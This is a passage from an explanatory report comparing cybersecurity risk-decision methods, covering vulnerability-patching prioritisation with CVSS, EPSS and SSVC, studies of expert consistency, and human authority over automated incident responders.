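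The test case had seven protections and twelve common software weaknesses. Each protection had a direct cost, which counted against the budget, and an indirect cost from slower systems, lower morale and retraining. The indirect cost is a long-term version of C. The researchers scored each method by the expected damage at the worst-defended target.

With no indirect costs, the large game did at least as well at every budget as the hybrid and knapsack methods, which gave identical results. With indirect costs, the large game was generally better on small budgets, but only the hybrid fully protected the weakest target on larger ones. The other two did not do so even with the maximum budget, because in their calculations the disruption from further protection outweighed its benefit.

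The scoring probably favours the hybrid because it counts damage from attacks but leaves out indirect costs. A method that accepts more disruption for more security is therefore not penalised for the disruption. Stopping short of that extra security may have been the right choice by net benefit. The inputs also came from general ratings of software weaknesses, not from measurements of how well the protections work.

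The large game's plans were also harder to follow. The plan for a budget of 18 units, when full protection cost 82, divided the defence among four combinations of protections in proportions of 41%, 36%, 23% and 0.1%. Fielder and colleagues interpret part of this as installing a web firewall on the most important 23% of the system. They worry that staff in a larger organisation would misread such a plan and end up with a weaker defence. An automated responder could follow it exactly, but people usually install standing protections.

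### Deciding which flaws to patch

Patching is the clearest case for comparing these methods, because organisations have more known flaws than they can fix at once and several public systems help them choose which to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, based mainly on how easy it is to exploit and what an attacker could do after exploiting it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit the flaw within 30 days. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from Carnegie Mellon University, is a decision tree that uses factors such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how much harm that could do to the organisation's work. Each path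 through the tree leads to a recommended action, such as patching immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update.

| System | Attack probability (q) | Success probability (s) | Preventable loss (B) | Disruption cost (C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS | Ease of attack only | No | Technical harm, not money | No |
| EPSS | Exploitation anywhere | No | No | No |
| CISA's list | Past exploitation anywhere | Only that a remedy exists | No | No |
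| SSVC | In categories | No | In categories | No |

None of them covers the disruption a patch would cause, which depends on the organisation's own systems. They also don't estimate s, which may be well below 1 if attackers can switch to another flaw.

Coverage and efficiency measure how well such a system picks out dangerous flaws. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that it recommends patching, and efficiency is the share of its recommended patches that fix an exploited flaw. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that publishes both CVSS and EPSS, compared two rules on about 139,000 known flaws in October 2023. It has since updated the EPSS model.

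| Rule | Flaws to patch | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% | 65% |

The EPSS rule misses more than a third of the exploited flaws. The CVSS rule catches 731 more of them but requires 76,289 more patches, or about 104 for each additional flaw caught. If each patch causes $50 of disruption, catching one more exploited flaw costs about $5,200. If a flaw that attackers exploit somewhere has a 1% chance of causing a loss at a particular company, the extra patching is worthwhile only if that loss would exceed about $520,000. A company with cheap, automatic updates might reasonably patch almost everything, while a hospital that has to take equipment out of use might not.

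A fixed EPSS cut-off has the same weakness as a detector that raises an alarm at a fixed score. EPSS estimates the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited anywhere, so an organisation must convert this into the chance of an attack on its own systems before using it in the net-benefit rule. That chance is much lower for a machine with no internet connection than for a public web server.

Organizations must also decide when to patch. In 2021 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws on its list by set dates, originally two weeks for most of the recent flaws and six months for older ones. A single deadline is simple to enforce, but the best delay depends on how quickly the expected loss builds up and how much waiting would save.

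Suppose a flaw gives attackers a 2% chance of causing the shop's $200,000 loss within 30 days, and the patch has an s of 0.9. Each day of delay then costs about $120. Installing the patch at midday would close the shop for an hour and lose $2,900 in profit, while waiting five days for a quiet night would reduce that to $300. Waiting costs $600 and saves $2,600, so the shop should wait. If attackers began using the flaw widely and the chance rose to 20%, five days of delay would cost $6,000, and the shop should patch at once. The two choices have the same expected cost when the chance is about 8.7%.

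Faster discovery of flaws shortens the best delay before patching if attackers also begin exploiting them sooner, but it doesn't make patching less disruptive. A shorter deadline may raise C, because staff have less time to test. The National Security Agency's outage in November 2026, which an official attributed to patching, shows how disruptive a security fix can be.

### Whether people choose consistently

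Conventional risk management leaves the final choice to people, who may disagree even when they have the same information. Dondo (2018), in *Cyber Security Decision Support for Remediation in Automated Computer Network Defence*, asked three security experts, each with at least ten years' experience, to choose among fixes for a test network, including patches and changes to firewall rules. The experts saw the same nine facts about each option, such as its cost, its effect on the organisation's work and how much of the attacker's possible route it would remove. They worked through 50 sets of options three times.

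An expert's choices in any two rounds matched in 72% to 92% of cases. Choices by different experts matched in only 46% to 72%, and all the selections agreed in 44%. Dondo concludes that automated defence needs a more consistent method. He proposes a formula that always produces the same ranking from the same facts. It represents the best and worst imaginable options as points, and scores each real option by how close it is to the best and how far from the worst.

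A responder can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always doing nothing. Dondo acknowledges that he had no correct answers for comparison, so the test can't show whether the formula or the experts chose better. The formula agreed with one expert in up to 94% of cases and with another in as few as 54%. Disagreement is also a poor measure of regret, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal options loses little utility.

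The formula uses nine facts, including the disruption a fix would cause, but it omits the probability of an attack. It also ranks the options only against each other, so it can identify the best fix on a list but not whether any fix is worth carrying out.

Llansó, Noteboom and McNeil (2019), in *Multi-Criteria Selection of Capability-Based Cybersecurity Solutions*, use a simpler weighted sum. A security engineer assigns weights to eight criteria, including the severity of the threat, the effectiveness of a protection and its effect on the organisation's work. If the shop gives equal weight to effectiveness and to avoiding disruption, and counts a shutdown as the maximum disruption, the scores are 1.00 for doing nothing, 1.29 for blocking, 1.53 for isolating and 0.99 for shutting down. Isolating ranks first, but the ranking would stay the same however unlikely the attack was, as with the fixed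 weights in ADEPTS. The method is meant for choosing standing protections, where fixed weights are more reasonable.

### What each approach does better

The standards are better than the net-benefit rule at establishing who has the authority to decide. The rule can show that isolating the server is worth $24,000, but it can't authorize the responder to take a business offline or determine whether customers' loss of privacy should count toward B. ISO's process requires someone to approve the treatment of a risk. Nelson and colleagues extend this to outside companies, whose contracts should state whether they may switch off a customer's services to contain an attack.

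Conventional methods also cover risks that never set off an alarm. An automated responder can't detect that the shop has no backups or that a supplier has too much access to its network. When there are many such problems, rough ratings are a sensible way to decide which deserve more work. FAIR and similar methods are better when a decision involves a lot of money, because they let a manager compare the expected saving with the price.

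The net-benefit rule is better at choosing between responses to a particular alarm. It counts disruption as a cost from the start and can justify a mild response on weak evidence. Its main weakness when presented to managers is false precision, since $24,000 looks more certain than "moderate". The shop can correct this by showing a range. If q could be from 0.2 to 0.4, isolating is worth between $6,000 and $42,000, and blocking would be better at the lower end.

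The approaches work best together when managers approve the responder's inputs instead of its individual actions. The shop's leaders could set the value of customer records, limit how many hours a month the responder may keep the server offline, and reserve the decision to shut the shop for themselves. A named owner would compare the responder's estimates with what happened. If alarms with a stated q of 0.3 were real only 20% of the time, the owner should correct the estimate, and the responder would then block the address on such alarms instead of isolating the server.
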